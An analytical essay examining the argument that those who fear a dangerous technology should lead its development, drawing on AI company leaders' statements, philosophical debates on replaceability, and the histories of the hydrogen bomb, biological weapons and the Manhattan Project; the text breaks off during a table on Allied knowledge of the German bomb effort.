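# Why leaders who fear a technology try to control it themselves

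## The argument for control and its premises

Some people try to lead the development of a technology they think could be catastrophic. The argument for control is that they should, because someone will build the technology anyway and others would build it less safely. Physicists who feared a German atomic bomb reasoned this way around 1940, and the heads of some of the largest AI companies reason this way now.

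In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The two went on to co-found OpenAI. Eleven years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the rival company Anthropic, gave a longer account of why Anthropic exists. He wrote that the company could make the overall risk lower than it would be without Anthropic by building AI carefully.

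Both men now say openly that they worry about the race their companies are in. In a September 2026 *Fortune* article, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh asked what it means to warn of a catastrophe while competing to make the technology more powerful. The usual answer is the argument for control. It is respectable and has a long history, but it needs more premises than its short versions state.

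### Plato's reluctant ruler

The oldest well-known form of the argument concerns government. In *The Republic*, written around 378 BC, Plato has Socrates explain why decent people agree to rule. They do it to avoid the penalty for refusing, not for money or honour, and the greatest penalty is "to be ruled by someone worse than oneself". They take office as a necessity, because they can find nobody better, or even as good, to do it. Socrates adds that in a city of only good people, the citizens would compete to avoid office as hard as they now compete to win it.

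The case for ruling is strong here partly because it concerns a city. A city will have a ruler whatever any one citizen decides. It has only one ruler at a time, so a good person who rules keeps a worse one out. And a decent citizen who agrees to rule does not make the office more dangerous. These conditions do not automatically hold for a technology. Perhaps nobody would build it. Several developers can build it at once, so leading does not keep anyone else out, and one more developer may make the others hurry.

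### Five premises

Spelled out for a technology, and put in the mouth of the person making it, the argument needs all of the following:

1. Someone will build it anyway.
2. Whoever builds it affects how dangerous it is.
3. I would be safer than the likely alternative.
4. My joining adds less risk than my control removes.
5. I will stay able and willing to steer or stop.

Short statements of the argument tend to include the first premises on this list and omit the last ones. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, calls the company's existence a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to developers who care less about safety. This statement covers the claims about inevitability, the builder's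 influence and Anthropic's relative safety. It leaves out how Anthropic's presence affects the pace of other developers and what would make Anthropic stop. The document also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. This fits the argument, which justifies building the technology only as a response to what others are expected to do.

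**Someone will build it anyway.** This premise is a claim about what would happen if a person or organisation stayed out. People usually support it with replaceability, the claim that if I refuse to do something, someone else will do it, so my refusal changes little. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei applies it at two levels. If one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast", and if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. But "nearly as fast" allows for some delay, and a refusal that delays a dangerous technology by a year has changed something. Replaceability also weakens the case that a particular careful builder is especially needed, because if many others are ready to build the technology, some of them may be careful too.

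**Who builds a technology affects how dangerous it is.** In his November essay, Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If that picture were right, the builder's identity would make no difference to the risk, and safety would only be a reason to stop or to persuade others to stop, not to lead.

**I would be safer than the likely alternative.** For this to be true, the newcomer must be safer than the developer it would actually displace, which may not be the worst in the field. Even a fairly reckless company meets this standard if its closest rival is more reckless, so the premise can be true while the technology remains far too dangerous to build.

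**My joining adds less risk than my control removes.** The risk added by joining is the race effect, in which one more competitor makes everyone hurry. Amodei grants that this risk is real. He says being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". People who make the argument set two benefits against this risk. The first is the lead, the time by which the front-runner is ahead of the next competitor, which it could in principle use for safety work. The second is what Anthropic calls a race to the top, competition in which one company's safety practices push others to match them. But a lead helps only if the front-runner uses it for safety, and a newcomer who catches up with the front-runner shortens that company's lead.

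**I will stay able and willing to steer or stop.** A founder with good intentions may lose the power to act on them to investors or a government, or may keep the power but stop wanting to use it. One safeguard is an exit condition, a circumstance in which a developer promises in advance to stop or hand over. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The principles that Altman (2026) set out for OpenAI in April, in *Our principles*, contain no such promise, as Euronews (2026) pointed out the next day. Amodei's November essay includes a looser promise, in a parenthesis,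 that Anthropic believes AI can be built safely and would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Outsiders can at least argue about how close a rival is to AGI, but it is much harder for them to establish what a company's leadership believes.

The list also assumes that the only choices are to lead or to stay out. Someone who fears a technology could instead do safety research elsewhere, lobby for regulation, or try to organise a joint halt. OpenAI addressed this in one sentence of its charter, asserting that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The argument needs this claim to get from worrying about AI to running a frontier company, one that builds the most capable AI models of its time. The claim is an empirical one about influence, and it could be false even if all five premises were true.

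### Person, company or state

The word "leader" refers to different things in different uses of the argument. In Plato it is a person. In Altman's email it is a new organisation, and the feared alternative is Google. In Amodei's account of Anthropic it is one company among others, and in the part of his January essay about authoritarian countries it is a group of states.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have given the state version its most careful statement, in order to attack it. An actor races to AGI, on the definition that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use, when the goal of getting there before others is what mainly drives its decisions about AI. They find four assumptions behind the view that a state (usually the United States) should do this:

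- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
- Some other state is already racing or probably will.

They then show the resulting choice as a table of payoffs for two states, where only the order of the numbers matters. If neither races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does (4 against 3 if the other holds back, 2 against 0 if it races), so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this model, the prisoner's dilemma, misdescribes the real situation, because racing raises the risk for the winner as well and because one state can influence whether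 another races.

A government can enter such a race out of national self-interest, without thinking it is the safer builder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that to say a state *morally* ought to race, one must also claim that its victory would be much better for the world. The case for a state to race becomes an argument for control only when that claim is added. Self-interest can also lead a government to accept a lot of danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

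The argument can go wrong when a speaker moves between these levels. If authoritarian states would press on after the democracies stopped, that is a reason for some democratic country to stay ahead. It is not yet a reason for a particular company to join several others already at work in that country, because the newcomer may displace a domestic competitor without affecting the foreign one. To use the argument, a company has to show that it is safer than the developers it would displace, and pointing to China does not show that.

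### Benefits, deterrence and money

People who lead the development of dangerous technologies usually have other reasons for doing so, and they often give these in the same paragraph as the argument for control. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". These are separate arguments. If nobody else were going to build the technology, a person moved only by the argument for control would have no reason to start, but a person who wants cures for diseases would have as much reason as before, and possibly more.

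Deterrence also differs from the argument for control in that it can work when both sides have the weapon. A state that builds a weapon to deter an enemy wants the enemy to believe that an attack would bring retaliation, which does not depend on either side being the more responsible owner. The argument for control depends on the safer party building the technology instead of the more dangerous one, or at least before it. If both end up with it on equal terms, most of the promised benefit is lost.

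The profit motive is harder to separate from concern about safety, because making money can serve safety as well as compete with it. Plato's good rulers avoided this problem by taking no pay. Askell and colleagues, however, describe Anthropic's commercial success as central to its mission, because revenue pays for research on the most capable models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. That may well be right, but it also means Anthropic can justify nearly any profitable decision on safety grounds, so an outsider cannot tell from the decision alone which motive produced it.

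### The arithmetic

A small sum shows how the premises depend on each other. The numbers are purely an illustration and nobody's estimate of any real risk; later sections examine each quantity. Call the person, company or state deciding whether to join "the newcomer", and let

- *p* be the chance that someone builds the technology if the newcomer stays out;
- *r* be the risk of catastrophe if a rival builds it;
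- *m* be the risk if the newcomer builds it;
- *q* be the chance that the newcomer, having joined, displaces the rival;
- *a* be the race effect, in percentage points of added risk.

Assume also that once the newcomer joins, somebody is certain to build the technology. If the newcomer stays out, the risk is *p* × *r*. If it joins, then with probability *q* the risk is *m* and otherwise it is still *r*, and the race effect comes on top. That makes *qm* + (1 − *q*)*r* + *a*, which rearranges to

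*r* − *q*(*r* − *m*) + *a*.

The middle term is the risk that the newcomer's control removes. If the rival has a 20% risk of catastrophe, the newcomer has a 10% risk, and the newcomer has a 30% chance of displacing the rival, control removes 0.3 × 10 = 3 percentage points. The risk with the newcomer in the race is then 17% plus the race effect.

| Chance someone builds it anyway (*p*) | Risk if the newcomer stays out | Risk if it joins, before the race effect | Joining lowers the risk if |
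|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 17% | the race effect is under 3 points |
| 90% | 18% | 17% | the race effect is under 1 point |
| 80% | 16% | 17% | never |

In the bottom row, joining still raises the risk, even though the newcomer is twice as safe as the rival and nobody hurries. Joining removes the one-in-five chance that the technology never arrives, and a 30% chance of being in charge does not make up for that. With these figures and no race effect, joining lowers the risk only if *p* is above 85%. The argument therefore requires it to be close to certain, rather than just probable, that someone else will build the technology anyway.

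The other quantities matter just as much. If the newcomer's own risk is 15% instead of 10%, control removes only 1.5 points, and joining raises the risk even when *p* is 90%. If the newcomer is likely to win, with *q* at 60%, joining lowers the risk even when *p* is 80%, provided the race effect stays under 2 points. Plato's city is the extreme case, with *p* and *q* both at 100% and *a* at zero, so the result depends only on whether *m* is smaller than *r*. Anyone who argues for control of a technology by saying only "better us than them" assumes those same values.

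The sum is crude, and some of its simplifications understate the case for joining. Joining may not make the technology certain to be built. If it only raised the chance from 80% to 90%, the risk would be 0.9 × 17 = 15.3% before any race effect, slightly below the 16% from staying out. The sum also holds the rival's risk fixed, whereas a race to the top would lower it. With *q* at 30%, each point off the rival's risk lowers the overall risk by 0.7 points. Another simplification overstates the case for joining. The relevant *m* is the risk on the day somebody finishes building, after years of competition and fundraising, and the person deciding whether to join can only guess at it from their intentions at the start.

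The calculation does not include benefits. Someone who expects AI to cure most major diseases within a decade, as Amodei does, might join in the 80% case and accept the extra point of risk. That could be defensible, but the justification would be the cures, and the newcomer could no longer claim that taking part makes the world safer.

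## The claim that someone will build it anyway

With the figures in the worked example, joining lowered the risk only if the chance that someone else would build the technology was above 85%. People who argue for control rarely estimate that chance. They tend to say only that the technology is coming anyway, which leaves open how often this is true and how far it justifies joining when it is. Philosophers have argued about the second question since the 1970s, and much of the argument goes back to a story about a chemist.

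### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, imagined a man called George who has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist is not keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will still be there if George refuses, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably push the research faster. He admits that he is offering to help George partly because the other man's zeal worries him.

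George hears a small version of the argument for control, but he makes the world safer by researching weapons half-heartedly. A company that wants to lead in AI cannot help in that way, because it has to work about as fast as its rivals and will want to hire the keen chemist too. Even if George should take the job, that alone is not a reason to found a laboratory.

Williams was arguing against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. He thought a utilitarian has to say that George should accept, and has to find the answer obvious. On that view, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, a doctrine Williams called negative responsibility. Williams objected on grounds of integrity: George's opposition to these weapons is one of the things his life is about, yet a utilitarian would have him set it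 aside as soon as someone else's plans change which act has the best consequences. Strangely, this gives a person who hates a field a stronger reason to join it the more reckless the other people in it are.

Even Williams did not think integrity should always decide the matter. In another of his examples, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives, and the captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim kills one himself. Williams supposed the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it, though he doubted the answer was obvious. An AI executive who believes his company is cutting the risk of human extinction will feel much more like Jim than like George. But Jim can see the captives, the captain has told him what will happen, and he can see that there is no other way out. Nobody deciding whether to start an AI company knows that much about what rivals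 will do over the next ten years.

### What a refusal changes

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover (1975) accepted utilitarian reasoning but still thought that people used the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" to excuse too much. He noted that a hired killer could say the same.

Glover's advice is to look for side effects. If a scientist takes a weapons job, the rejected candidate may or may not find useful work elsewhere, but a scientist who refuses can choose work that is useful. Refusing on principle also makes weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job planning to work slowly has to keep up a lie for years, and Glover thought such a lie would be hard to confine to one part of life. He called side effects that reinforce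 themselves "spirals". One of his examples is a run on a currency, where each person who stops buying gives others a reason to stop.

Glover conceded that the side effects can favour accepting. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do right to accept, but only because he is obscure. Glover remarked that it could matter a great deal if somebody like Bertrand Russell broke ranks, while most people attract no such interest. The founders of frontier companies are more like Russell. When a famous researcher says that a technology is too dangerous to build, investors, recruits and ministers notice whether the researcher then declines to build it or raises billions to do so.

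People sometimes make the weaker claim that their own part is too small to matter. Glover answered with a story about a hundred hungry bandits who raid a village at lunchtime. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. They begin to feel guilty, so when they return a week later, each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so no bandit does anyone noticeable harm, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that a person who adds to a gradual harm is responsible for a share of it, in this case a hundredth. He called this the principle of divisibility.

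The speed of a field is a matter of degree in the same way. One more laboratory might bring a dangerous system forward by four weeks, which nobody could detect, but ten would bring it forward by nine months. The principle doesn't apply when there is a perfect substitute, such as a spare bandit who would take exactly the same beans if one of the hundred stayed at home, but perfect substitutes are rare in ordinary life. The next-best candidate takes longer to find, does the job a little worse and leaves a gap in the place he came from, so refusing a job often has a small effect even when it seems to have none.

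Other critics think it is a mistake to count effects at all. Glover discusses a principle he found in Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture: the lie may come into the world, and may even rule it, but not through me. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz later made the idea more exact in his book *Complicity* (2000). He argued that people who intentionally take part in what a group does share accountability for it, whether or not their own part made a difference. Glover had little patience with refusal for its own sake, because other people may suffer so that the refuser can keep clean hands. He also thought that when we admire people for refusing, we too easily assume they chose rightly. His view seems fair as a guide to what to do, but complicity still affects who must answer for the result. If an AI company builds something that kills people, the fact that a rival would have done so a year later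 is a poor defence.

### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, which surprised most American officials. Some physicists and politicians wanted to respond by building the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", in which an atomic bomb ignites hydrogen fuel. Its power had no natural limit because its makers could always add more fuel, which was cheap. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether it should begin an all-out effort to build the bomb.

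The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that all eight members present thought an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb would be wrong at that moment. They differed only on the terms of abstaining. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, signed an annex stating that nobody should ever produce the bomb and that it "might become a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex in even stronger language, which tied American renunciation to an invitation to other countries to join a pledge.

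The committee opposed building the Super even though it put the chance of success within five years at better than even. The majority argued that an American programme would not deter the Russians from building one, and that if they ever used it, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. Fermi and Rabi added that even if nobody policed the pledge, instruments could probably detect preparations that had reached the stage of a test. The same report still called for more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use, and it backed the "booster", an atomic bomb that uses a little fusion to raise its yield.

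*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) summarises the case for building the bomb. Herbert York, a physicist who had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote that the bomb's supporters thought Soviet success was only a matter of time, so holding back meant at best choosing to become a second-class power. Some came to this view reluctantly. *Time* reported that the chemist Harold Urey was "very unhappy" to conclude that the country should build the bomb, but did not think it should lose the arms race on purpose. Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate, had written to Fermi in October 1945 that if the bomb was possible, they could not prevent it and could only delay it by some years.

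Harry Truman sided with the supporters. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), issued on 31 January, he said he had directed the commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, the hydrogen bomb included, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. York's chronology gives the tests that followed:

| Date | Country | Test | Explosive yield |
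|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first true superbomb | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | "King", a very large atomic bomb | 0.5 megatons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4", partly fusion | a few tenths of a megaton |
| March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a superbomb that aircraft could carry | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | the first Soviet superbomb | a few megatons |

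York then asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had ignored the example. The Americans would still have had King, which was at least as powerful as Joe 4. The Joe 4 test would have set off an American crash programme, with better computers than in 1950 and results from the booster tests. York estimated that this programme would have produced a superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956. In his "worst plausible" case, the Soviet Union would have produced its own in November 1955, as it did in reality, within months of the Americans. York thought a gap of that size would have meant little, since it usually takes several years to turn a successful test into a large number of weapons. He thought Soviet designers would more likely have needed until 1957 or 1958, because there would have been no Mike test to show them that a much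 better design existed.

York wrote in 1975 without access to Soviet records, and some later evidence is awkward for him. He suggested that Soviet scientists might have learned about the design from Mike's fallout, but veterans of the Soviet programme said after the Cold War that they had got nothing useful from it. Andrei Sakharov, one of the programme's leading designers, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness and pressed on either way. That counts against the majority's hope of limiting war by example. It does much less to weaken York's estimate of what the United States would have lost by holding back, because his worst plausible case already had the Soviet Union pressing on without delay.

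The claim that someone would build the hydrogen bomb anyway was probably true, but the United States could still have held off at a tolerable risk. By York's dates, American restraint would have delayed the first superbomb anywhere by about three years, even if Moscow had ignored it, and by then Stalin was dead. York thought Eisenhower and Khrushchev might then have agreed not to build it, though he put the chance at well below even.

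The Americans could have waited safely because they had a large stock of atomic bombs and could detect Soviet tests. A country or company that falls behind in AI may have no equivalent of either. If a lead of a few months in AI were enough to dominate the world, as those who argue for racing assume, York's reassurance would not apply to AI.

### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which the United States already had. He ordered the stocks destroyed and limited research to defence. His officials doubted that the weapons were of much military use to a country with a nuclear arsenal. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued to them that American research would pioneer a cheap way of killing on a huge scale, which poorer states could then copy. His argument reverses the case for control, since it implies that a leader's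 own work on a technology helps to spread it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with tens of thousands of staff, did much of the work, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's claim to have ended the American programme and assumed it was merely better hidden than before.

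This case is among the best historical evidence for the first premise, because the Soviet Union continued its programme after a public American renunciation and a signed treaty. Yet the United States lost little by abstaining. It could still deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and an American germ programme would not have saved anyone in Sverdlovsk or made Soviet smallpox safer. In the terms of the worked example, *q* was close to zero, because American scientists, however careful, could not have displaced Soviet ones.

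Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons offers only limited reassurance. The world was partly lucky, because an accident with smallpox could have spread far beyond one city. Nixon's generals also did not much want the weapons, which made them easier to give up than something that makes money.

### Whether anyone could stop AI

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives his reasons in the same sentence: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. These are mostly reasons why stopping would be undesirable. Only the point about authoritarian states bears on feasibility, and there he assumes that those states would continue development.

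Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) collects fuller versions of the case in order to dispute them. One is that many developers could build dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, argued that suitable chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, he wrote, five others could do it too. Another is that campaigners in the United States would mostly slow American companies, probably the careful ones first, while capable Chinese developers kept working outside the reach of American law. A third, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated but seems not to share, is that the more powerful the capabilities a line of research promises, the surer we can be that somebody will want to pursue it.

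The strength of this argument depends on who makes it. A single company can say with some confidence that others will continue if it stops, because several are already building AI. The leading American companies as a group could be less confident, since their joint withdrawal would remove much of the field's money and talent. The American and Chinese governments acting together could hardly make the argument at all. When an executive calls AI inevitable, this is usually true if only their own company stops, but much more doubtful if the others they could try to persuade stop too.

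Grace replies that societies hold back valuable technologies quite often. Countries with very different cultures have almost entirely avoided human cloning and the genetic modification of babies without explicitly agreeing to, and a researcher in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. Biologists organised a moratorium on some early DNA-splicing experiments and then wrote rules for the work. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Even when nobody is trying to slow a technology down, a large reward may not make people hurry to develop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

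Grace's list is uneven. It includes nuclear weapons, which nine countries now have, and she wonders whether some of the other weapons on it are just not useful. Several of the technologies were only delayed. Gene editing is probably her best example, because a country that pursued it might gain an advantage. But that advantage would take a generation to appear, whereas an AI company can start selling a better model the day it is ready. AI is a harder case than most of these, but her examples are enough to show that being valuable doesn't make a technology inevitable.

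Grace also thinks a temporary halt would be useful, and that people dismiss it because they round small quantities down to nothing. An extra year would give safety researchers another year of work and give politics time to change, and she points to February 2020 as a month when people changed their minds very fast. Amodei's position now allows for a delay. He calls a stop infeasible but wants companies and governments to slow frontier development together, which would make no sense if they couldn't change when the technology arrives.

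### How the belief makes itself true

The prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise has each side racing whatever it expects of the other. Grace offers a different game, in which the expectation decides everything. Two players each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, provided that both survive, and if anybody builds at all there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses ten. The average results for one player are:

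| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds back | −10 | 0 |

The best choice is to copy the rival. If the rival builds, building loses six units and holding back loses ten. If the rival holds back, building loses one unit and holding back loses nothing.

In practice a player has to guess whether the rival will build. Let *b* be the probability the player gives to that. Building then yields −6*b* − (1 − *b*) on average and holding back yields −10*b*, so building is better when *b* is above 20%. Suppose both players think there is a 10% chance the other will build. Both hold back, and neither loses anything. If both think the chance is 30%, both build, each loses six units on average, and each can say afterwards that it was right about the other. The two cases differ only in the players' guesses, since the technology and what the players want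 are the same.

Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and the result depends on them. If the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game becomes an ordinary arms race. Above 90%, building is never the better choice. But she counts a catastrophe as no worse than losing the contest. If each player loses a hundred units in a catastrophe instead of ten, a 10% chance of one is enough to produce the same pattern, with the same 20% threshold. Many people who run AI companies have put the risk at about 10% or higher.

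Public talk of inevitability also influences what people do. An executive who says that others will build AI regardless is signalling to those others that the executive's own company will build it too. Some investors and engineers will conclude that they may as well join the winning side, and governments may decide that regulation is pointless. Each of these decisions brings the technology closer and makes the prediction a little more likely to come true. Belief in a rival can persist with even less encouragement, as it did among Alibek's colleagues at Biopreparat, who still assumed there was an American programme after the Americans had shut it down.

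Grace accepts that holding back alone is still a mistake in this game if the rival is certain to build, but she suggests talking to the rival. If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, she points out, then China is very well placed to propose that both slow down. Talk alone may not bring *b* below the threshold, though, because a rival that meant to build in secret would say the same things. Each side also needs a way to see that the other is holding back. The Americans had one for hydrogen bomb tests, but neither side had one for germ weapons.

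## The atomic bomb project and the fear of Germany

In 1939 the physicists who feared a German atomic bomb could not see what German scientists were doing. They guessed from what they would have done in Germany themselves, and concluded that Hitler's enemies needed a bomb too. People who argue for control cite this case more than any other, with some reason. The physicists were sincere, many of them had fled the government they feared, and few rivals in history have been worse. The case is also an unusually good test of the argument, because the fear proved mistaken before the bomb was finished, and everyone working on it then had to decide whether to continue.

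### Szilard tries secrecy first

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, was teaching in Berlin when Hitler took office in January 1933. He kept two packed suitcases in his room and left by train about two months later. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) wrote that he had expected Hitler to get into power because of how the Germans around him reasoned. They asked what good it would do to oppose the Nazis, decided that they would only lose their influence, and did nothing. This reasoning closely resembles replaceability, and Szilard blamed it for Hitler's success more than the strength of the Nazis.

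Szilard had also read a novel by H. G. Wells, *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. In September 1933, in London, he saw how atomic energy might be released. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever a neutron split one of its atoms, then in a large enough mass each split atom could split two more, and so on. He applied for a patent in the spring of 1934. He had no rival to beat yet, but he wanted to hide such a dangerous idea, and he later gave the patent to the British Admiralty because only a government could keep it secret.

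*Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent, and disliked secrecy on principle. Then, in December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons split uranium. Szilard, now in New York, took his worry to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Each man thought he was being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

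By March 1939 the Columbia group had found that uranium releases neutrons when it splits, and Szilard and his friends came close to organising a ban on publication. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, and Niels Bohr agreed to help although he doubted it would work. Physicists in Britain and Washington also promised to cooperate. The plan failed in Paris, where Frédéric Joliot's team was doing similar experiments. Joliot believed in open science, thought nuclear power was much closer than nuclear bombs, and feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first. His team also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia physics.

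The French assumed that somebody else would publish anyway. Yet Weart found that when they first detected these neutrons, only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment. In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. Within days two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the German army that nuclear physics might yield an explosive far stronger than any in existence, and that the first country to use it would have an advantage nobody could overcome. Szilard's friends soon told their own governments much the same.

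Physicists outside Germany largely stopped publishing on fission about a year later, with mixed results. Fermi did not publish his finding that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists misjudged graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce, though historians disagree about how much this delayed them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb.

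### The case for a counter-threat

With secrecy failing, Szilard turned to governments. In the summer of 1939 he went to Albert Einstein, who was famous enough to get a president's attention. Einstein wrote in *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* (1939), dated 2 August, that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. He asked only for a link between the government and the physicists, a supply of ore, and help finding money for research. He didn't say outright that the United States should build a bomb. Roosevelt received the letter on 11 October and set up a committee, which got $6,000, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The full industrial effort began only in December 1941.

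A stronger push came from Birmingham, where two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* in March 1940. Others had imagined a bomb made of tons of ordinary uranium. Frisch and Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, could destroy the centre of a big city. They underestimated the amount but were right that an aircraft could carry the bomb. They argued that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, so the best reply to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They urged Britain to start at once, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. They doubted that Britain could decently use it, because the wind would spread radioactive material over civilians.

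The British government convened a committee to look into an atomic bomb. Frisch and Peierls could not sit on it because they were refugees, but its chairman arranged for them to act as consultants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. The committee's report in the summer of 1941 strongly influenced the American decision to build the bomb.

This was an argument for deterrence, and a deterrent only has to be ready by the time the enemy has a bomb. People hurried because they thought that if Hitler got one first, he would win the war before anyone could threaten to retaliate.

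In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, recalled thinking of a bomb in February 1939 and trying to push it out of his mind, because he did not believe scientists should make such weapons. But he worried that German scientists might have fewer scruples. After Germany overran Poland he began work, telling himself that the Allies needed the bomb so that nobody would use it. He later said he had used this argument "to still my conscience". He also came to think that the bomb would not have deterred Hitler, who in his last days might well have ordered the destruction of London whatever happened to Germany afterwards.

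The fear was reasonable in 1939. Germans had discovered fission, Germany had excellent physicists and a supply of uranium, and its government would plainly have used the bomb. Finding out whether a bomb was possible cost little, and if it was, a late start might have been fatal. But the fear did not settle what any one physicist should do. Max Born and Lise Meitner, whom the Nazis had driven out of Germany, had as much reason to fear Hitler as Szilard did, yet both refused to have anything to do with the project, as Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb*.

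### What the Allies learned about the German effort

Among American scientists, the fear peaked in mid-1942, as the United States moved from research to production. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) quotes a memo from that June by Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He assumed that clever people with the same facts would reach the same decision, but he had no intelligence about Germany. Around the same time, the Germans, who did have many of the same facts, were deciding that a bomb would take an immense effort that they could not manage in wartime, and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either.

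Compton's fear seems to have been genuine, but as Wellerstein observes, it also helped him get what he wanted, which was a faster American programme. Over the next three years the evidence for a German bomb fell away:

| Date | Who | View of the German effort |
|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | Arthur Compton | Germany may be a year ahead |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence | The German programme is going nowhere |
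| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, head of the American project | German use is unlikely, but nobody can safely rule it out |
| June 1944 | Henry Stimson, secretary of war | "We had been" in a serious race |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Alsos mission | Germany has no bomb and will not have one soon |
| Spring 1945 | Alsos teams in Germany | Confirmed |

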